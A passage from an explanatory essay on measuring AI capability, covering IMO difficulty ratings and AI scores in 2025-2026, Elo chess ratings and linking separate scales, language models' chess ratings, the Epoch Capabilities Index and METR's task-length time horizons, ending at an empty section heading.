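Placing AI systems on Chen's scale assumes that problems have roughly the same order of difficulty for machines as for people, but this was not true in 2025. Problem 1 had the lowest rating on the exam, 5, yet no public model solved it in MathArena's test. Problem 3 had the highest rating of the first five, and Chen notes that it was the only problem any public model solved consistently.

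Problem 1 is about covering a triangular array of points with a given number of lines. A contestant can solve it by noticing that, if there are at least four lines, one must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same type, so repeating the step reduces the problem to a triangle that needs only three lines, which can be checked by hand. Chen's solution needs one sentence for this reduction, while the experimental models from OpenAI and Google needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham attributes this to a lack of spatial intuition and guesses that the models needed more thinking time to find a way around it.

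This weakens his claim that the five problems were no harder than those AI could already solve. The claim is true in terms of Chen's ratings. But if difficulty for a machine depends on which machines solve a problem, problem 1 was harder than problem 3, and the experimental models solved something that had defeated every public model on the same paper. The gap between 25 and 50 is a gap on a human scale. It is very likely a gap for AI as well, since problem 6 defeated all the models and most of the contestants, but its width for AI is unknown. (Other comparisons of human and model results also find that the two orders differ.)

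### Forty-six contestants on the same score

The jump in difficulty before problem 6 also made it hard to separate the best human contestants. The IMO's official *Results* list 630 contestants and 72 gold medals in 2025, with a cut-off of 35 points. Marcus and Davis count 26 contestants above 35, which leaves 46 on exactly 35. They and Chen give 45, but that would make only 71 gold medallists. The blog analysis in ilreb's thread also gives 46 and adds that 35 was the most common score. The most common score was last enough for gold in 1994.

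Only six contestants got full marks on problem 6 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Another 55 got some credit, and the remaining 569 got none. Five of the six solvers had perfect scores overall.

Problems 1 to 5 are worth 35 points together, so a contestant needs points on problem 6 to score more than 35. At least 20 of the 26 contestants who scored above 35 therefore did so with partial credit on problem 6, usually a single point. A contestant could earn that point by finding the best arrangement of tiles without proving it was the best. The ranking from about 7th to 72nd place thus depended largely on small amounts of partial credit on a problem that hardly anyone could solve.

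Because 46 contestants tied on 35 points, the 2025 Olympiad could not award the usual number of gold medals. Gold is meant for roughly the top twelfth of contestants, which would have been 52 people. A cut-off of 36 would have given 26 gold medals, and the cut-off of 35 gave 72. Those 72 medals went to 11.4% of contestants, the highest share since 1981.

*IMO medal boundaries*, an analysis of past decisions, describes a 2015 suggestion to split such ties by comparing the sums of the squares of contestants' scores on each problem. This favours a few complete solutions over many partial ones. It would have done little in 2025, because everyone with five complete solutions and nothing on the sixth problem has the same sum, 245, and no scoring rule can separate identical results. A problem rated 35 or 40 would probably have separated many of these contestants.

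### IMO 2026

In June 2026, a participant in ilreb's thread noted that MaxProof, a newly published AI system, had also earned full marks on the first five problems of the 2025 Olympiad and nothing on the sixth. MaxProof could have been considerably better than the 2025 models, or somewhat worse, and still scored the same 35.

AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that a month later, models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 42 out of 42 at IMO 2026 in Shanghai. Xiaohongshu said that the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, had to answer within a time limit, and sent their solutions to the organisers for grading. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42. Only seven of the 666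 human contestants got full marks.

The 2026 exam seems to have spread out the best human contestants more evenly. The US results in the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) are partial evidence of this. Two of the team had perfect scores, one came 9th with 39 points, and another came 13th with 37. The other two came 90th with 26 and 205th with 21. All six solved problems 1 and 4, while problems 2, 3 and 6 separated them. On problem 3, two got full marks, three got 4 points and one got 1. The cut-off for gold was 29, so gold medallists could score from 29 to 42 points, compared with 35 to 42 the year before.

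The same spread was useful for comparing weaker AI systems. In *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, Cline, a company that makes AI coding tools, ran eight models on the 2026 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, scored 30. Other AI models graded the answers, so DeepSeek's one-point margin over the gold cut-off could easily be a grading error, but the 12-point difference between the two models is less likely to be one.

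The 2026 paper revealed as little about the limits of the leading systems' ability as the 2025 paper had. In 2025, the next hardest problem after those they solved was far too difficult for them, and in 2026 they solved every problem. Das concluded that the frontier of AI had "officially moved well past IMO math", but perfect scores cannot show how far it had moved.

The two contests also leave much of the progress between them unrecorded. The best AI score rose from 35 to 42, the equivalent of one extra problem. In that time, the leading systems went from having no results on new IMO problems with difficulty ratings between 25 and 50 to solving every problem on the paper. Some of them may already have been able to solve problems rated 35 or 40 in July 2025, and if so, part of the apparent gain came from the choice of problems. The change was largely complete before the 2026 contest, since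 Anthropic's June model already had a near-perfect score on that year's USAMO. Even with a perfect spread of difficulty, annual papers could not have dated the change more precisely, because the systems crossed most of the scale between one July and the next.

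## Chess ratings and the joining of separate scales

Chess players can be tested more often than Olympiad contestants, who wait a year for their next test, and most can easily find an opponent of about their own strength. Their results determine a rating, a single number that predicts how a player will score against anyone else in the same group.

The best-known rating system dates from the late 1950s and takes its name from its inventor, Arpad Elo. If a player's opponent has a rating D points above hers, her expected score in one game is

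E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Her expected score is 0.5 against an equal, 0.24 against someone 200 points stronger and 0.09 against someone 400 points stronger. After the game, her rating changes:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

Here S is her actual score and K controls how much one game can move her rating. If K is 20, she gains 15 points by beating an opponent rated 200 points higher and drops 5 by losing. These gains and losses balance out in the long run if her rating is right, but if it is too low, she scores better than the formula predicts and her rating climbs.

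*Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) traces the formula to a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, notes that the update rule is a standard way of fitting that model. After each game, the rule moves both ratings a small step in the direction that makes the result more likely.

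The Elo formula is the one-parameter IRT model with opponents in place of items. If we multiply both ratings by ln(10)/400, it becomes the formula for the probability of solving an item, with the opponent's strength as the difficulty. One logit is about 174 rating points.

Chess has a difficulty ladder that nobody had to design, because people play at almost every level. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) cites figures for chess.com, where about 63 million players have an average rating of 611 and Magnus Carlsen is at the top with 2,839. Test A, with its two clusters of items ten logits apart, is like a chess club whose members are all rated either 1,000 or 2,737. A newcomer near the middle would beat nearly all the weak players and lose to nearly all the masters, so the club would learn little more than that she falls between the two groups.

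### How many games a gap costs

Suppose a tester wants to measure the rating difference between two players to a standard error of 25 points. To keep things simple, ignore draws. One game gives P(1 − P) units of information on the logit scale, where P is the weaker player's chance of winning. Converting to rating points gives

games needed = (400 / ln 10)² / (25² × P(1 − P)) ≈ 48.3 / (P(1 − P))

Estimating the rating difference between two equal players takes about 190 games. Estimating a difference of 800 points equally precisely takes about 4,900, because the weaker player wins only one game in 101. Those games would include about 49 upsets, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that count. At a difference of 1,200 points, upsets are about a tenth as common, so it takes about 48,000 games to collect a similar number.

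An intermediate player greatly reduces the number of games needed. If she is 400 points from each of the others, the tester can measure the two shorter distances and add them up. To keep the standard error of the sum at 25 points, each distance needs a standard error of 17.7. That takes about 1,170 games per pair, or 2,340 in all. For a gap of 1,200 points, two intermediate players reduce the total to about 5,300 games.

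| Intermediate players, evenly spaced | Games to measure 800 points | Games to measure 1,200 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,900 | 48,400 |
| 1 | 2,340 | 6,500 |
| 2 | 2,980 | 5,260 |
| 3 | 4,230 | 6,030 |
| 5 | 8,030 | 9,520 |

Adding too many intermediate players raises the number of games needed again, because every extra link adds error and the tester has to measure each one more precisely to compensate. The total is lowest when neighboring players are about 417 points apart, a gap at which the stronger player wins 92% of the games. An even match gives the most information per game, but it links two players of equal rating, so a chain of even matches never gets from one end of the scale to the other.

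Players rated 400 points apart are also close enough together to measure a newcomer. At worst, she is midway between two of them, 200 points from each, and a game against either still gives 73% as much information as an even match.

These sums assume that the Elo formula is right, and for computer players it may not be. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a study in which the Bradley–Terry model fitted the results of about 200 chess programs poorly. One program may be unusually good against a particular rival, for example. If A is 400 points better than B in their games, and B is 400 points better than C, A may be only 600 points better than C when they play each other. Linking A to C through B would then overstate the gap by 200 points, however many games the tester ran. Using several intermediate players at each level would at least reveal the problem.

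### Groups that rarely meet

The Elo formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to everyone in a group would leave every prediction within the group unchanged. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks AI-built artifacts by having them compete, sets the starting point by fixing the average rating at 1,000. Two groups that never play each other have separate starting points, and no number of games within the groups can determine the gap between them.

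Even a few games between the groups help, but having so few limits the precision of every comparison across groups. With 100 games between players of equal strength, the standard error of the offset between the two groups' ratings is about 35 points. If one side is 800 points stronger, the standard error rises to about 176 points. Everyone in a group shares the same error, so the ratings within each list can look very precise even when the distance between the lists is very uncertain.

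The best chess engines, the programs that play chess, have ratings of about 3,600 on some lists, roughly 760 points above Carlsen's 2,839. They are certainly much stronger than any human, but they earned their ratings almost entirely against other engines, so the difference between the ratings doesn't measure how much stronger they are.

Human ratings differ between websites as well. *ChessArena* (2025), which tests language models at chess, puts the average rating on human platforms at roughly 1,600, nearly 1,000 points above the chess.com average that Kolasani and colleagues cite. Some of this difference comes from who plays on each site and some from where each scale starts. A grandmaster must have reached 2,500 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, whereas the median grandmaster's rating for fast games on the website Lichess is 2,730.

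Researchers who rate chess-playing AI systems often add their own scales. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, rates a chess model by its games against the Stockfish engine set to a strength of 2,000, and warns that this setting is not a FIDE or Lichess rating. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated a rating. Those five used different rating systems and different opponents, so their ratings can't be fairly compared.

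Even in a well-connected group, ratings can fail to show progress. If every player improves by the same amount, the results stay the same and so do the ratings. An engine with fixed settings doesn't improve, so it is a better reference than a human player for measuring change over several years.

### Puzzles as opponents

The difficulty of a chess puzzle is also fixed. A puzzle shows a position from a game and asks for the best move or series of moves. Lichess had about 5.4 million puzzles in October 2025. It rates them by treating each attempt as a game between the solver and the puzzle, which the puzzle wins if the solver fails. Lichess calculates the ratings with Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

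A puzzle's rating thus measures its difficulty on the same scale as the solvers' ratings. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) used 4.4 million of these puzzles to train models that compose new ones. The rating system can rate new puzzles without an expert to judge their difficulty, but it needs enough people to attempt each one. It also can't place a puzzle that everyone fails, because the puzzle's rating would keep rising.

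Puzzle ratings based on human solvers' results carry over to language models at least roughly. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Lichess puzzles rated from 400 to 2,800. The models solved higher-rated puzzles less often, and their success rates ranged from 6% to 55%.

The puzzles rated below 2,000 in this set need one or two correct moves, and those above 2,000 need three to five. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right, so this scoring may account for some of the drop at higher ratings. Lesort and colleagues caution that rating and length are not independent measures of difficulty here.

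### From random play to real engines

Language models were at first so bad at chess that games against ordinary engines could not measure their skill. Stockfish's adjustable rating goes no lower than about 1,320, and a model that loses every game at that setting might have any rating below it.

Kolasani and colleagues therefore started with the weakest opponent they could think of, a program that picks a legal move at random. Each of 44 models played 30 games against it. Models trained to reason at length won 45% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Most of the other models' games ended early because the model broke the instructions, for example by repeatedly giving illegal moves. OpenAI's o3, set to medium effort, won all 30 games, so the random player was too weak to measure it.

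For the better models, they added the engine Dragon 1, which has 25 skill levels. Level 1 plays at about 250 on the chess.com scale, and each further level adds 125 points. At low effort, o3 scored 758, somewhat above the average chess.com player.

This left two sets of results, one against random play and one against an engine. To join them, Kolasani and colleagues had the random player face each of Dragon's four lowest levels 1,000 times, which gave it a rating of −122. By the formula above, those 4,000 games give a standard error of about 13 points, and half of the information comes from the games against level 1. That level is 372 points above random play, close to the spacing that needs the fewest games to link a chain. Giving the random player a round number, such as 400, the lowest rating that Lichess allows, would have been easier but would not have measured how far random play is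 from a real engine.

The project's public *LLM Chess Leaderboard* now uses the random player as a rated opponent, so a model that has never played Dragon can get a rating on the same scale. The leaderboard leaves the rating blank if a model won or lost every game. Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that by September 2025 the newest models, such as GPT-5, could beat an average chess.com player.

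The joined scale has weaknesses that its error bars don't show. Against Dragon's level 5, o3 scored 71.9%, which on its own implies a rating of about 950. Against level 10 it scored 3.0%, which implies about 810. Both are above its overall rating of 758, so it must have done worse against the easier levels than the Elo formula predicts. A likely reason is that Kolasani and colleagues included games that ended in technical failures, such as timeouts. A model that loses some games this way will lose them against weak opponents too, and the Elo formula counts each of those losses as evidence of very poor chess.

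The lowest levels of the scale also measure something other than chess skill. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73% against the random player when it had to request the board and the legal moves before moving, and 97% when it got this information at the start. This change in the instructions made a difference of roughly 400 rating points, although the exact figure is very uncertain because each version was tested over only 30 games.

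### A ladder that starts too high

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) used much stronger opponents, eight engines rated from 1,978 to 2,865 on the Lichess scale. Each model played four games against each engine. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2,201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 2,071, while their own specialised model, Queen, reached 2,697.

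By the Elo formula, Gemini's and Sol's ratings each have a standard error of about 90 points after 32 games against these opponents. Their ratings differ by 130 points, which is about one standard error of the difference and too small to show which is better. Queen's lead of roughly 500 points over Gemini is far more convincing. Bhaskar and colleagues would have liked to run more games, but a game with Sol often cost more than $15. At $15 a game, the 190 games between equals in the earlier example would cost about $2,900, and the 4,900 games across an 800-point gap would cost about $74,000.

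The engines' ratings suited the leading models, but no engine was weak enough to measure the weak ones. C1-4B, a small chess model from an earlier project, lost all 32 games and received a rating of 514. Two stripped-down versions of Queen received the same rating. But 1,000 tactical puzzles did separate the three models. C1-4B avoided a mistake on the first move 43% of the time, compared with 10% and 1% for the other two.

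Bhaskar and colleagues mark the 514 with an asterisk, and it gives very little information about C1-4B's strength. A player rated 1,500 would lose all 32 games more than half the time. A few games against weaker opponents would have been much more useful than further games against these engines.

o3's 758 and Sol's 2,071 are ratings on different scales, and the models received the position in different ways, so the difference of about 1,300 points does not measure progress. Dragon could help join the scales, since its highest level is rated about 3,250 on its own scale and its middle levels could play the engines that Bhaskar and colleagues used.

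### The Rosetta Stone method

AI benchmarks also form separate groups, and no single test covers the whole period from early language models to current ones. Early models took tests that current models would ace, and would have scored zero on the tests used now.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models, which is only about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had taken every test. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and each model has a capability, C. The predicted score is

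score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the two-parameter IRT formula with a whole benchmark in place of an item. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer together in difficulty.

Models tested on several benchmarks link the benchmarks' scales, just as shared opponents link chess players' ratings. Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the published scores. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

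A shared model is a good link only if its scores on both tests are far from 0% and 100%. The difference between 50% and 51% is 0.04 logits, but between 98% and 99% it is 0.7. So if a model scores 98% on an old test and 2% on a new one, we can tell that the new test is much harder, but not how much harder. A test of intermediate difficulty would help, just as an intermediate player does in chess.

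On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, a little less than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This trend doesn't depend on any one test. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out randomly chosen benchmarks, the yearly gain nearly always stayed between 0.43 and 0.64.

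A joined scale can also help distinguish a real acceleration from a jump caused by a test. Several benchmarks may saturate in quick succession because models are improving faster, or because those benchmarks happen to have steep slopes and similar difficulties. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because when they simulated steady progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

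### Why near-zero tests look too hard

In late 2025, the hardest benchmarks on the scale appeared far beyond the best models. Ho and colleagues thought the method probably exaggerated this gap, because few models had scored well on the newest tests.

The curve relating capability to score is almost flat far below a benchmark's difficulty, so very different difficulties predict nearly the same score. Suppose a model with a capability of 2.6, about the level of GPT-5, scores 2% on a new test. That score fits a curve with a slope of 5 and a difficulty of 3.4, in which case leading models improving by 0.55 units a year would reach 50% in about 17 months. It fits a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 4.5 equally well, in which case they would need three and a half years.

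Scores of exactly zero also push the estimated difficulty up, as they do for a single item that nobody solves. The method's penalty for extreme values keeps the estimate finite but also partly determines it.

The formula is uncertain in this range. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the published scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. With the straight line, a score of zero means only that the model is below a certain level, so a test just out of reach looks the same as one that is decades away. The existing scores don't show which version is right for the hardest tests.

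A chess tester who lacks a weak opponent can turn down an engine's strength, but a benchmark designer who needs a stronger model to measure a new test's difficulty usually has to wait for someone to build one. Until then, easier tests can show how fast models are approaching the level of the new test, though not exactly how far below it they are.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results come in. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first among 198 models with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Like Elo ratings, the index has no maximum, but measuring each new leader still requires benchmarks that it hasn't saturated.

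Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a general score. For a score in a particular field, such as mathematics, it requires results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

The index lets readers compare groups of models that have scores on different tests. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. It also warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily for popular benchmarks. If so, the true gap is larger. Joining the scales can't correct for this, because every link between them may share the same bias.

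### What one number leaves out

Two models with the same capability score can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a picture was taken. Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench. Burnham analyzed nearly the same data and found a second pattern behind the scores, which he called "Claudiness", of strong coding combined with weaker vision and mathematics.

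A single number still predicts most scores fairly well. For benchmarks with results from more than 40 models, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. It is least useful for specialised systems, which Epoch AI says may get low general scores even if they excel in their own field. A chess model like Queen would do badly on nearly every benchmark in the index. For someone worried about one dangerous skill, a score for that field is a better guide than the general index, if there are enough suitable tests to calculate it.

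Ho and colleagues also used average scores for the method, because item-by-item results are often unavailable. One odd effect is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the scale, although the questions and answers would be the same.

Average scores also hide any difficulty gaps inside a benchmark. The formula assumes that scores follow one smooth S-shaped curve as models improve, but scores on a bimodal test level off between the easy items and the hard ones. If two models on that flat stretch had taken no other tests, the formula would give them almost the same capability, even if one was much more capable. Other benchmarks can correct this mistake, but only if their items cover the missing difficulties and both models have taken them.

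## Task length as a difficulty scale

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. This scale is easier to understand than a chess rating because everyone knows what an hour of work is. METR then gives each AI system a time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks the system should complete with a given probability, usually 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system's own working time doesn't count and is usually several times shorter.

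METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart quickly became one of the best known in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for "extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### How METR estimates a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the time people need. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions as the AI systems. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives a single very slow attempt less weight than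 an ordinary average would.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians, reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

Each AI system then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

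log odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects how capable the system is, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log odds are zero, which is 2^(α/β).

Suppose a system has a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.6. The curve then gives these chances of success.

| Human time of the task | Chance of success |
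|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 14% |

This system's 80% horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time, is 48 minutes. One logit of difficulty corresponds to slightly more than a threefold increase in task length, so tasks of 4, 12 and 36 hours would be more useful for testing this system than tasks of 4, 5 and 6 hours.

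METR's formula is nearly the one-parameter IRT model, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of a difficulty estimated from AI results. This is a big advantage for hard items, because METR can time people on a task even if every AI system fails it.

Using task length as a difficulty scale assumes that human time predicts difficulty for AI, which is true only on average. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the systems. If only length mattered, a system's repeated attempts at a task would all have had the same result about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time. Tasks of the same length therefore differ a good deal in difficulty, and METR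 needs many tasks of each length to average out the differences.

### Too few long tasks

METR had many short tasks but few long ones, and this shortage mattered more as AI systems improved. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems.

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
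| Tasks of 8 hours or more timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8 to 21 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Doubling time of the leading horizon since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

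Adding more long tasks made the estimates for strong systems much more precise. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, so the top of the scale depended mostly on estimates of how long people would take.

The revision also made progress between the same systems look faster. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The move to new testing software explains relatively little of the change.

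On the old suite, time horizons for systems released since 2024 doubled every 109 days, which already amounts to about tenfold growth a year. The new suite's doubling time of 89 days amounts to about 17-fold. Some readers still took the revision as news about AI. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported growth of about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024.

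The gain in precision lasted about a month. In February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound was now more than five times the estimate. Short tasks could barely narrow this range. With the slope from the earlier example, a system with a 12-hour horizon would solve 98% of eight-minute tasks, so each would give about a thirteenth as much information as a 12-hour task.

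The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. METR fits one curve to tasks of every length, so if a strong system fails a few very easy tasks, the whole curve becomes shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried other reasonable curves on recent systems, which cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a system that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve has too few parameters to fit both ends separately.

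A few tasks can also change a horizon a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and excluding those tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to roughly seven hours. The model had done very well on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and METR thinks those scores are legitimate.

METR had also had few tasks at some shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that the leading systems of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Their topics were public, so a developer could have raised its score by training on similar work, even unintentionally. One reader replied that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of results and on similar trends in other datasets. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it doesn't make the estimated horizon of any one system more reliable.

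In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." It added no more systems until it had a new suite in November.

### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made her predictions for 2026 on 14 January, when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. If the trend since 2019 continued, the longest horizon would be slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She chose a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

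Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called these figures much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon. She didn't take the figure of 12 hours literally, given the width of the interval. She was more impressed by the individual results. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. (METR's count of 31 includes tasks of exactly eight hours.)

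Her conclusion doesn't depend on where in the interval the true horizon lay. Over the ten months left in the year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 60 hours if it doubled every 131 days and to about 130 hours if it doubled every 89 days. The full range runs from about 27 hours, using the bottom of the interval and the slower trend, to about 700 hours, using the top and the faster trend. Even 27 hours is above her January median, so the test could show that her forecast was too low, but not by how much.

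Cotra's new guess was that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, but she doubted that METR could write enough long tasks to check this.

### Equal steps in time, unequal steps in difficulty

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so an improvement from 3 to 30 minutes takes up as much space as one from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two are equally large for AI systems. They used results from 26 systems on the 228 tasks and replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, f:

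log odds of success = α − β × f(log₂(t))

The curve f has to rise with human time, but it can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others. All the systems share this curve, so it converts human time to AI difficulty in the same way for each of them. In a fuller version of the model, each task also has its own difficulty, which may be above or below the curve, and related tasks tend to deviate in the same direction.

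The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI on average. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

To check this, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, keeping related tasks together, and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The flexible curve beat a straight-line model on all 12 of their accuracy measures, and that straight-line model beat METR's original on 11. Most of the improvement was for systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the curves nearly coincide. This changes how large the advances of the GPT-4 period look but barely affects the estimates for recent systems.

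The flat stretch may occur because people need a few minutes to read the instructions and get started, however easy the task. Another possible reason is that METR took its shortest tasks from a separate collection, which may differ in kind from the rest. Whatever the cause, a straight line fitted to a nonlinear relationship will shift when the mix of tasks changes. This may partly explain why the January revision cut the horizon of a later version of GPT-4 by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

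Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes count as a single level of difficulty. A test-maker who spaced tasks evenly by how long they take people would put too many at this level. A small gain in ability there could also multiply a model's time horizon several times, even if the horizon were estimated correctly.

METR's published horizons mostly avoid this problem, apparently because METR's straight line produced a good IRT ability scale labeled in minutes and hours. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. The time labels are least accurate between 2 and 30 minutes.

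Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, where one degree is always the same increase in temperature. If he is right, we can say that a particular measure is improving exponentially, but not whether AI is. The logit scale only partly solves this problem. A gain of one logit always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, but it needn't be worth as much on this suite as on another.

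The conversion from time to difficulty is also unknown above about 30 hours, where the old suite ended. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could become unusually flat or steep there. Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. A one-hour task, such as finding the cause of a failed test, is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long project is fairly easy to divide. METR already excludes obvious cases, and would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task. But if most very long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, a system that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to handle projects of almost any size, and its horizon would then rise sharply after a small gain in ability.

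Cotra thinks dividing a long project into smaller tasks probably won't fully work, because the people on it still need to understand how the parts fit together. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a project that is easy to divide would count as short.

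### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the time humans take on each task as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The confidence intervals became 14% wider. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

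The horizons themselves were less secure. If METR's workers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong and might have needed much longer. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR also points out that its workers start each task without background knowledge, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project, which would make the horizons too long.

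The doubling time is steadier because a constant error cancels out. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth from one system to the next stays the same. An error that varies with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks. The horizons of the newest systems would then be too low, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

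The same problem could arise from expert estimates, which METR used for 26 of the 31 longest tasks. The chart understates recent growth if experts tend to underestimate the length of long projects, and exaggerates it if they tend to overestimate.

### The November 2026 update

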